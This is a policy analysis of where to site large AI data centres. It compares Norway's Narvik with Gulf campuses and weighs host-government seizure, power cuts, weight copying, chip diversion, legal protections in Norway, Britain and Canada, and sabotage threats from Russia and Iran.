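The price helps explain why Nscale is willing to build a power station. Spread evenly over six years, $45 billion is $625 million a month. A 460 MW campus would save about a third of that in a full year by paying northern Norwegian instead of German electricity prices, so here too starting early is worth more than cheap power.

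Nscale's prospectus lists Monarch's power capacity as 2 GW in the first half of 2028, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. If that figure refers to generators, Nscale plans 45% more generation than computing capacity, partly as a reserve and partly to run the cooling.

Monarch is still only a plan. Rijo reports that Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements when it filed the prospectus. Microsoft had earlier signed a letter of intent to take all of Monarch's capacity. Schulz writes in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client* that the deal reportedly fell through over the summer. Both campuses are due to deliver their first capacity in 2027, so Nscale's plans are much better evidence of an American advantage in size than in speed.

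They suggest that a neocloud finds gigawatts where it can generate its own electricity. The same prospectus says Nscale owns or controls more than 10 GW of power across its sites, most of it from Monarch's long-term plan. A developer can't easily generate its own power in northern Norway, where Equinor's Melkøya plant is switching from gas to the grid. Alberta is the closest allied equivalent to West Virginia.

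Developers elsewhere seem to be making similar choices. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to run entirely off the grid. North America's share of the power in new proposals fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, which suggests that more developers are looking abroad.

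### What a 230 MW site can do

A finished Narvik site would have about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. The low figure assumes the chips that Epoch AI expects in the UAE and a less efficient building. The high figure assumes the newer chips that Epoch AI expects at Narvik and a more efficient building.

Such a site is well suited to serving users. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and answers requests independently, so a developer can spread the copies over many sites. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the cable route from Narvik to Frankfurt is 3,000 km, a message takes about 30 milliseconds to go there and back. A large model usually takes much longer to start answering, so the delay matters little for chat or for long agent tasks. It matters more for live speech and for software that makes many short requests in a row.

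The site could also run experiments. Researchers test new ideas on many small training runs before committing to a large one, and those runs don't need to exchange data with each other. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that final training runs took only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer could therefore keep a medium-sized site busy with research even if it never trained a flagship model there.

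Narvik could even train a model of the size that was at the frontier in 2025. The largest run listed by *Power & grid demand*, a website that compiles Epoch AI's data, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 35% of that in practice. At the low estimate for Narvik:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (210,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) = 6.8 million seconds, or 79 days

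At the high estimate it would take 30 days. But frontier training runs have since grown, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, projected that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If such a run took three months, Narvik alone would need between 14 months and three years to do the same work, and by then other developers would have released better models.

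OpenAI has larger options in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico campus will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, at least nine times as many as the Narvik site would have when finished.

### Training across several sites

Narvik could still contribute to a frontier training run if a developer split the work between several campuses. Usually, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After each step, the sites exchange the updates they computed, average them and apply the result, so that every copy stays the same.

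That exchange needs a lot of bandwidth. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, every site has to send about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange has to keep pace:

16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

A modern pair of optical fibres can carry several times as much data, so a company with its own fibre could do this. Over an ordinary 100-gigabit connection, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

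Distance matters much less for this method. A signal would take about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km from Narvik to Texas, which is 0.5% of a 10-second step. Delay becomes a serious problem if engineers split a single copy of the model between sites, because chips that share the work of one layer must exchange results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges in each, even the 15 milliseconds from Narvik to Frankfurt would add six seconds to every pass through the model. Developers therefore keep that kind of work inside one building or campus.

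Researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In their main experiment, eight groups of chips exchanged data once every 500 steps, and the resulting small language model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way. Exchanging data that rarely would cut the required bandwidth in the trillion-parameter example from 1.6 terabits to about 3.2 gigabits per second.

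However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. Charles and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew. But their largest models had about 10 billion parameters, as did INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024. Frontier models are probably at least a hundred times larger, so these results are promising but not conclusive.

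Large companies already link their campuses. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that both sites can work on the same job. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a 10 GW training run across about two dozen American sites was technically feasible. Those sites would average around 400 MW, nearly twice Narvik's first stage.

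Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, is easier to spread across sites. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts is much like serving users, so a remote site can do it and send back only text and scores, as long as it regularly receives updated weights. Copying a trillion-parameter model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take under three minutes. Prime Intellect used this arrangement in 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers in many places.

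### Several medium sites instead of one large one

Eight or nine completed sites like Narvik would have about as much hardware as Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2. Together they could serve users, run experiments and generate attempts for reinforcement learning nearly as well as a single campus, and an accident at one would leave the others running. The largest campuses also do some of this work. Anthropic will use its capacity at Monarch partly to run its Claude models, according to a Norwegian news item, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026).

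Small sites can also open quickly. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reports that between the end of August and mid-November Nscale opened two more data centres and doubled its active chips to 50,000. The 25,000 added chips would need only about 55 MW at the power per chip planned for Loughton.

One large campus remains the better choice for the biggest training runs. Its engineers can move chips freely between jobs, and it needs less long-distance fibre. If a run were split across sites in several countries, the sites would have different chips and start dates, and the slowest could hold up the rest. Narvik's grid connection may also come with interruptions, which the other sites would have to work around. Each site would hold a full copy of the model weights, so the developer would have more places to protect.

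Dividing a gigawatt among several sites doesn't reduce the total power needed, but it makes it easier to use small amounts of spare grid capacity. Eight sites the size of Narvik would need 1,840 MW of connections, or 44% of the grid capacity Norway has reserved for data centres. A developer could look for that capacity in several countries, but would then face a separate grid queue and set of rules in each.

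The Emirati plan to spread 4 GW over several sites suggests that this tradeoff can be acceptable for large projects when safety requires it. But in the UAE, a single government can choose the sites and also controls the power supply.

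## What a host government can do to compute on its soil

The control that helps the Emirati government build an AI campus quickly would also let it interfere with the campus once it was running. Norway's government has less control, and the courts can overrule it, but it still has considerable power over any data centre in the country.

### Seizing a site or cutting its power

A government that seized a data centre would get the buildings, the electrical equipment and the chips. At Epoch AI's general estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be worth about $5.8 billion. The government could use the chips to run models that anyone can download, or to train its own.

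A government that openly seized a data centre would struggle to keep the American developer's service running. The operator could revoke passwords and encryption keys from abroad, and the United States could refuse to supply spare parts and new chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), adds that a model in a local data centre falls behind without updates from its developer. Open seizure therefore makes most sense for a government that has already given up on American technology, for instance after changing alliances.

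Cutting the power is easier. The state doesn't have to enter the site, it can present the cut as a technical necessity, and it can restore the supply later. In a real shortage it gains electricity for homes and hospitals. In a dispute it gains a cheap way to hurt the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If a 1 GW campus paid $80 per MWh, a month without power would cost the two sides very different amounts:

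Operator's lost revenue: 10 × $200 million = about $2 billion

Power company's lost sales: 1,000 MW × 730 hours × $80 = about $58 million

A host government would lose more by cutting off a campus if a local company owned part of it, as G42 may in the UAE. An operator with its own power station is harder to cut off, unless the state also controls its gas supply.

### Getting at data and model weights

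A host government can copy model weights without removing the original, so the owner may never find out. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. With the weights and enough chips, the government could run the model without the developer's restrictions, for surveillance or cyberattacks. Customers' data could also be valuable, especially if the customers included foreign companies or officials.

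The government could order the operator to hand over the data and tell no one. It could also secretly recruit an employee or place an agent at the firm that maintains the cooling system. An insider could stay for years and learn the site's security measures.

Encryption helps against both methods. The operator can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in another country, releasing them only to servers that pass a check of their software. Local staff then can't hand over a usable copy, even under threat of prison. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government with months of undisturbed access to the servers has more ways to defeat this protection than a hacker working from abroad. Background checks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would make secret access harder, provided the host doesn't choose the staff.

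### Diverting chips

A host government can send chips on to another country or let a foreign customer rent them remotely, perhaps in return for money or a favour from Beijing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while some larger processors are much harder to steal.

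Inspectors can find missing chips by counting them, but a count can't detect misuse by customers who rent the chips remotely, so the operator also has to check who its customers are and what they run. If the US government learns of diversion, it can punish it by stopping further deliveries.

### Using the threat

A host may gain more by threatening these actions than by carrying them out. It could hint that a permit or the power supply depended on an arms sale or early access to a new model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of countries hosting compute to the oil cartel OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of global compute would give such a group influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Brookings adds that the cost of relocating data centres would make this leverage hard to undo.

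CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a mutual dependence in which Washington would rely on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, and the Gulf would rely on American technology to diversify its economies. The United States has the stronger position as long as hosts need its newest chips. A developer can also protect itself by keeping enough capacity free in other countries to move its most important work there, though few have any to spare.

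### The case against autocratic hosts

The Emirati constitution, like Norway's, promises compensation for expropriated property. But a foreign company that challenged the Emirati state would have to argue its case before judges appointed by the country's rulers. G42, the local partner, would be unlikely to side with the company, because the president's brother controls G42. The country also has no free press or opposition party to expose a secret order.

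Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. They cite the Gulf governments' close ties to China, their wish to use AI for surveillance and social control, and the danger of attack by a neighbour. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) makes a similar case against loosening controls on the UAE, but it shares two authors with the Carnegie research, so the two are not independent.

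Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that undemocratic governments could in principle expropriate large data centres on their territory and use the AI inside for their own ends. But he considered this a smaller danger than China, which develops frontier models itself.

Members of Congress have worried mostly about China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. Just Security reports that lawmakers have also echoed US intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's relationship with Beijing. While Stargate UAE awaited security clearance, US officials were concerned that its data centres might involve Chinese staff or technology, according to a Reuters report cited in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*.

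The financial reward for accepting these risks is fairly small. In the Carnegie model, which leaves out the effects of the Iran war, a data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States. If an early seizure destroyed the data centre's entire value, a 3.4% chance of seizure would cancel that advantage. This calculation includes only the investor's loss. If a government copied the weights of a dangerous model, much of the harm would fall on other people.

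### The reply

According to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called fears about the Gulf "naïve" and argued that closer ties with trusted partners there are worth the risk.

Supporters of Gulf sites argue mainly from the hosts' self-interest. The UAE has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which quotes the ambassador as saying "We are not hedging". Seizing one campus would probably end chip deliveries to all the others. In 2023, G42's chief executive also said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

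American companies can keep control of daily operations, choose their own staff and write contracts that send disputes to arbitrators abroad. But arbitrators can't make a state return an asset. When Djibouti seized a container terminal from the Dubai company DP World in 2018, a London tribunal found that the contract was still valid, yet DP World didn't get the terminal back.

Supporters also warn that refusing the Gulf would push it towards China. Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes a longer and more complicated route to AI through Beijing. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* counters that China can't make enough advanced chips even for itself, so Washington can insist on tough terms. Production figures support that view for now, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States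 in 2026. The warning would be more persuasive if Chinese output caught up, but even then it would be a better argument for selling chips to the Gulf than for storing the weights of the best American models there.

A host government's self-interest is good protection against open seizure or a long power cut, because either would be visible to everyone and would harm the host. It is much weaker protection against secret copying, which harms the host only if someone discovers it.

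### What the Gulf deals require

Microsoft has the most detailed published agreement, a binding one with the Emirati company G42, in which it invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. The companies drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft's export licences added further conditions.

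By November 2025 Microsoft had chips in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so copies of some American models' weights were probably already in the country.

That same month the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, considers the requirements unclear. It also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, has enough resources. The bureau lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025.

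G42 is also testing a system meant to show American partners, in real time, who is using the chips and for what. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the system but noted that it was voluntary. The UAE Embassy's website says it uses cryptography to track every workload, but this is weak evidence that the system works. The same page says the first 500 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus will come online in 2026, although in December only the buildings for 200 MW were complete.

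In July 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped requiring chip export licences for Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and for approved companies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. Both are supposed to have become American companies by then.

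Just Security argues that the change removed the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China, and left Washington able to see less. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the press exaggerated the change, since companies must still be approved by name. Washington therefore still decides which companies get chips, but it has given up some of its ability to check what they do afterwards. The April expiry date gives Washington a chance to demand better terms from G42.

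Most of the published safeguards address diversion to China or theft by outsiders. Customer checks and chip tracking would not stop the Emirati government from cutting the power. Physical security rules would help against secret copying only if Emirati officials couldn't override them.

### What restrains the Norwegian government

Brookings warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which may not align with American interests. Norway's government has many of the same powers as the UAE's, but it needs a legal basis to use them, and a company can challenge their use in court.

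Article 105 of the Norwegian constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property for public use. Article 97 bans retroactive laws, and Article 89 gives courts the power and duty to check laws and government decisions against the constitution. Norway has also incorporated into its own law the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. To take over the Narvik campus in peacetime, the government would need a law that allowed expropriation for its purpose, and it would have to pay Nscale full compensation, which removes most of the financial motive for a takeover.

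Norwegian courts have enforced these limits even when large sums were at stake. In 2007, parliament changed how shipping companies were taxed and tried to collect tax that the old rules had let them postpone. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010, by six votes to five, that this broke the ban on retroactive laws, and the state lost billions of kroner in revenue.

Investors have less protection against changes to future terms. In 2013 the government cut charges for new bookings in Norway's gas pipelines by up to 90%. Foreign-backed investors who had recently bought stakes in the pipelines sued, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for the state. A data centre faces the same risk of changes to its grid charges, electricity tax or connection terms. The grid freeze of November 2026 delayed developers without taking anyone's property.

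The state can also gain control through conditions an owner accepts in advance. In 1918 Norway's Supreme Court upheld hydropower licences that required private owners to hand their plants to the state without payment when the licences expired. If Norway introduces its planned licensing scheme for data centres, developers should look carefully at any conditions on emergency access or priority for Norwegian users.

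### Security, foreign owners and surveillance in Norway

The Norwegian Security Act, in force since 2019, lets ministries impose security duties on companies whose infrastructure is important to basic national functions. These companies have to protect their sites and admit state inspectors, and some staff need Norwegian security clearance. Applying the Act to the Narvik site would help keep foreign spies out and give the Norwegian state a say in who works there.

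Anyone buying a large stake in a company subject to the Act must notify the authorities, and the government can block the purchase or attach conditions. Section 2-5 also lets the government stop almost any activity that threatens national security, even if another law permits it. In 2021 the government used this power to prevent Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, a supplier to the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. It could likewise block a sale of the Narvik campus by Nscale to an unfriendly buyer, which would suit Washington. But section 2-5 is broad enough that a future government could also use it against an American tenant.

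Norwegian police generally need a court's permission for secret surveillance. During a search, they can order anyone who works with a computer system to help open it. A technician at Narvik might therefore have to unlock a server, but couldn't provide a key held only by engineers in the United States. No criminal case seems likely to justify copying a whole AI model.

A law passed in 2020 lets Norway's foreign intelligence service collect communications that cross the country's border in bulk. The service needs court approval to search them and generally may not spy on people in Norway. Much of the traffic from a campus serving the rest of Europe would cross the border, though encryption would hide most of its content. A committee appointed by parliament oversees the intelligence services. A company might still not know about an order against it, but officials who broke the law would have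 to deceive both judges and the committee.

### War and power shortages

The Norwegian government faces fewer legal limits in an emergency. If the country is at war or its security is in danger, a 1950 law lets the government issue rules that would normally need parliament's approval. Separate legislation allows the armed forces to requisition property. In April 1940, after the German invasion, the government requisitioned about 1,000 Norwegian merchant ships outside occupied territory.

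In a similar crisis, Norway might want the Narvik chips for its own defence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that countries without their own compute may lose access to foreign AI when they need it most, which gives even a friendly host a reason to claim some of the capacity on its soil. The American developer might need the same chips to serve its own government, and compensating their owner wouldn't replace the lost computing time.

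A power shortage is a more likely emergency. Under section 6-1 of the Energy Act, the authorities can ration electricity and force customers to use less in exceptional circumstances. They would have good reason to cut power to an AI campus before cutting it to hospitals or home heating. At Narvik, they could face that choice in a dry winter if the region's power surplus had shrunk. Statnett may also disconnect some new users after a fault. A developer could sue if the authorities singled out its site without good reason, but probably not if they applied a fair ranking to all customers.

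### Britain and Canada

British courts are independent, but they can't strike down an Act of Parliament. In 1964 the country's highest court ruled that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament then passed a law that cancelled the debt retroactively. Today a court could declare such a law incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the law would remain in force until Parliament changed it.

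Parliament can also legislate within a day, as it did on a Saturday in April 2025, when it let ministers take control of operations at British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. In a wider emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act allows ministers to requisition property with or without compensation, under regulations that lapse after 30 days unless renewed. Britain also has a code for switching off electricity area by area in a severe shortage.

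The British government can block or undo takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. In 2022 it ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory.

Britain's surveillance law is a greater concern for developers than Norway's. A minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive warrants. With a judge's approval, ministers can also issue secret notices that require communications companies to remain able to provide access to data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud storage encryption from British users after reports that it had received such a notice. A cloud provider might face a similar demand for customers' data, though using such a demand to obtain model weights would stretch its purpose.

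Canada's Charter of Rights doesn't protect property. Courts presume that the government must pay for what it takes, but a legislature can override that presumption with clear enough wording. In 2008, Newfoundland and Labrador seized hydropower assets and timber rights from AbitibiBowater, a company incorporated in the United States, and barred it from suing over some of the losses. AbitibiBowater brought a claim under the North American trade agreement, and the federal government settled for C$130 million. The trade agreement's replacement no longer lets American investors make such claims against Canada, so a data centre owner in the same position would have fewer remedies.

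Canada's federal government can block foreign investments on security grounds, or order investors to sell. In 2022 it made three Chinese companies sell their stakes in Canadian lithium firms. Canada's security service needs a Federal Court warrant for intrusive surveillance. Courts can review the use of federal emergency powers, but their rulings may come late. The government invoked the Emergencies Act against the trucker protests in February 2022, and the Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that this had been unreasonable.

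Norway has stronger formal protections for property than Britain or Canada. Neither Britain nor Canada is likely to seize an American AI campus, mainly because each has so much to lose in its relationship with Washington. Supporters of Gulf sites rely on the same kind of self-interest, but a British or Canadian government would also have to defend a seizure to voters, a free press and independent judges.

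### When American courts disagreed

The United States' own treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how uncertain court protection can be. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without those restrictions.

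Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat under two separate laws, which sent the company's challenges to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court found the designation under one law illegal. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also noted that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its restrictions or see directly how the Pentagon used its model.

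On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, explains that the judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that only Anthropic's actions mattered, and gave the Pentagon more deference because national security was involved. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the law to stop hostile actors who use deception. CCIA warns that the ruling could turn ordinary contract terms into a security risk.

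The two results do not directly contradict each other. The government argued in September that the designations were separate actions under different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

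The case was about government contracts, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat the seizure of a data centre. But it gives reason to doubt that judges in a democracy will reliably stop a government that cites national security, and Norwegian, British and Canadian judges may show similar deference. The case also weakens the assumption that a developer is safe from such pressure at home, since Anthropic's own government threatened to compel it. Even so, Anthropic could publish its objections, make the government produce its evidence and win in one court. A company in a dispute with the Emirati leadership could expect much less opportunity to do these things.

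### The risks compared

| Risk | Autocratic host | Allied host | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Rulers can order it; fear of losing American chips and protection is the main restraint | Needs a legal basis; compensation is normal, and constitutionally required in Norway | Requisition in war; emergency laws in Britain; weaker property rights in Canada |
| Power cut | The state controls the supply and can use it as a threat | Grid companies and ministers have to follow rules that courts can review | Lawful rationing in a shortage, probably with data centres among the first to lose power |
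| Demand for data or weights | The operator has little chance of a fair hearing | Usually needs a warrant or a judge's approval | Secret orders, especially in Britain; keys held abroad limit what local staff can hand over |
| Insiders | Security services can place people through a local partner | Law and oversight restrict the state's own spying | State inspectors and security clearances; illegal spying that nobody discovers |
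| Diversion of chips | Possible through smuggling or remote rental, especially to China | Little motive, and better enforcement | Criminal smuggling and poor checks on customers |
| Leverage | One ruler can combine all these threats in private | Courts, voters and the alliance make threats costly | Changes to taxes, grid terms or licences, and disputes with Washington |

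## Sabotage and espionage by other states

Norwegian law restrains Norway's government but not Russia. Narvik is about 450 km from the nearest Russian territory and 650 km from the Russian Northern Fleet's main base. In the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST)'s *National Threat Assessment 2026*, PST head Beate Gangås calls the country's security situation the most serious since the Second World War.

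### What an attacker could reach

An attacker could shut down the Narvik campus without entering it by cutting the few high-voltage lines that bring its power across the mountains. Repairs there after the March 2025 storm lasted until May. In March 2024 arsonists burned a pylon near Berlin and halted Tesla's car factory for about a week. Under the rule of thumb that spreads equipment costs over five years, a week without power would cost about $11 million for the first 100 MW at Narvik. Damage to the site's own transformers could take far longer to repair, because new ones often take years to arrive.

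The dams are a smaller weakness because dozens of hydropower stations feed the northern grid, so losing one would hardly affect the campus. A hacker who got into the systems that control the lines could do more damage. Russian military intelligence did this in Ukraine in December 2015, when it opened breakers at substations and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours.

The seawater cooling plant would add another weak point. If the pumps stopped and Nscale had no other cooling ready, it would have to cut back computing within minutes. Seglsten published Nscale's drawing showing where the pumping station and heat exchangers would stand at the Bjerkvik boat harbour.

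Fibre is less of a problem because data can leave Narvik overland, south through Norway or east through Sweden. Cutting a seabed cable would therefore not isolate the campus.

The campus is also near sites of military importance. Narvik's ice-free port and its railway to Sweden handle iron ore, and NATO could use them to send troops and supplies to Sweden and Finland. Evenes air station, about 35 km west of Bjerkvik, hosts Norwegian F-35 fighters and maritime patrol aircraft. A war could bring attacks on all of these sites, though the campus doesn't need any of them to operate.

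### Dams, cables and satellite signals

On 7 April 2025 hackers took control of a small dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a floodgate. About 500 litres of water a second escaped for four hours, enough to fill nearly three Olympic swimming pools. The dam mainly serves fish farming, and Water Power Magazine reports no injuries or damage.

Norwegian officials blame Russian or pro-Russian hackers, but it isn't clear that the Russian state ordered the attack. In August 2025 Gangås became the first official to blame Russian hackers, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). A pro-Russian group called Z-Alliance had already claimed responsibility, The Record reports. In its 2026 assessment PST blames "a pro-Russian hacktivist group" without naming it, and calls the operation unsophisticated. The hackers got a lot of attention by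 publicising it on social media, which was probably their aim. Large hydropower stations have to meet stricter security rules than a fish farm's dam, so the case is weak evidence of how easily someone could break into one.

The evidence on undersea cables is more mixed. In January 2022, one of the two cables between the Svalbard archipelago and the Norwegian mainland failed. Police thought human activity had probably caused the damage, but dropped the case for lack of evidence. NRK found that a Russian trawler had repeatedly crossed the cable, which is suspicious but could also have been ordinary fishing. The other cable kept Svalbard connected.

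In April 2026 Britain and Norway disclosed a covert Russian operation in northern waters. Euronews' *UK and Norway foil Russian submarine plot to survey undersea cables* (2026) described it as surveying. In MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise*, a Reuters story from September, two unnamed Western officials said that during the same operation Russian submersibles near Svalbard had rehearsed using a new weapon against cables, and that British, Norwegian and American forces stopped them before they finished. Russia damaged no cables. Norway's defence minister confirmed the joint operation on the record, but the two officials are the only source for the weapon. The Kremlin denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries.

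The maritime analytics firm Windward counts at least 11 cables damaged in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Ships' anchors caused several of the breaks, and prosecutors have struggled to prove intent. Swedish prosecutors judged one case from January 2025 to be an accident. The tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable and several data cables on Christmas Day 2024, but a Finnish court dismissed the charges against the ship's officers for lack of jurisdiction.

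Jamming of satellite navigation is much more common. Pilots over eastern Finnmark, next to Russia, have lost GPS signals on and off since 2017 and almost daily in recent years. Norwegian authorities trace the jamming to Russia's Kola Peninsula, and this attribution is firm because engineers can measure where a signal comes from. The jamming should have little effect at Narvik, because mountains and the curve of the Earth block most of a distant jammer's signal at ground level. A data centre that sets its clocks by satellite can also keep accurate backup clocks.

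There is no public record of a foreign state physically attacking a Nordic data centre. The best-known cyberattack on one was probably criminal. In January 2024 the ransomware group Akira encrypted servers at a Swedish data centre run by the Finnish company Tietoevry, disrupting payroll systems at many public agencies.

### What Norway's security service expects

In February 2025 PST had seen no attempts at Russian sabotage in Norway but thought Russia would probably try that year, according to S&P Global (2025). A year later PST wrote only that Russian intelligence "may see benefit" in sabotage. The softer wording may reflect a slight decline in sabotage across Europe in 2025. The newer assessment may already be out of date, since some Western officials told Reuters in September 2026 that Russian activity had increased again. Germany closed a Russian consulate after an attempted drone attack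 in August on Leipzig/Halle airport.

PST considers property and logistics linked to support for Ukraine the most likely targets for sabotage, though it warns that other civilian infrastructure could also be affected. That puts Narvik's port and railway at more risk than its data centre. PST also describes Norway's northernmost counties as especially exposed to intelligence work, but singles out the border areas of Finnmark, which are hundreds of kilometres from Narvik.

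Norway has made some Russian intelligence work harder. It has reduced the number of Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, and it bars Russian ships from mainland ports, except for fishing vessels at Båtsfjord, Kirkenes and Tromsø. PST therefore expects more spying from civilian ships that have Russian crews but fly other countries' flags. Narvik's ore port is a sensible place to look for such ships because it receives foreign cargo ships all year.

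Iran is a threat in Norway too. PST thinks Iran may attack Western interests there through property damage or destructive cyber operations. Iran sometimes uses Swedish criminal networks that are also present in Norway. Even a data centre in the Arctic could interest Iran if its tenant is American.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

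Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used those particular buildings. Iran could still disrupt banking and payments and hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Microsoft, the main customer at Narvik, and Nvidia, the chip supplier there. A campus can therefore become a target because of the companies associated with it, regardless of what its computers are doing.

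Cloud companies protect customers against accidents by dividing each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies. If one zone fails, the others take over. This design failed in Bahrain because the strikes damaged several zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Six months later, AWS told customers that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had been able to restart in other regions from backups or copies.

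An AI developer could protect its model weights in the same way, but the chips are much harder to replace. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, one 25 MW building at Narvik with all its equipment would be worth about $725 million, while the Iranian drones probably cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map that purported to show its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Besides air defences, the redesign of the wider Emirati project may include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Such measures would also make sense for a campus near a NATO air base, but developers in a peaceful country may be unwilling to pay for them.

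Russia has shown that it will attack data centres in a war. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile strike had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine had moved much of its data to servers abroad just in time.

### Stealing model weights

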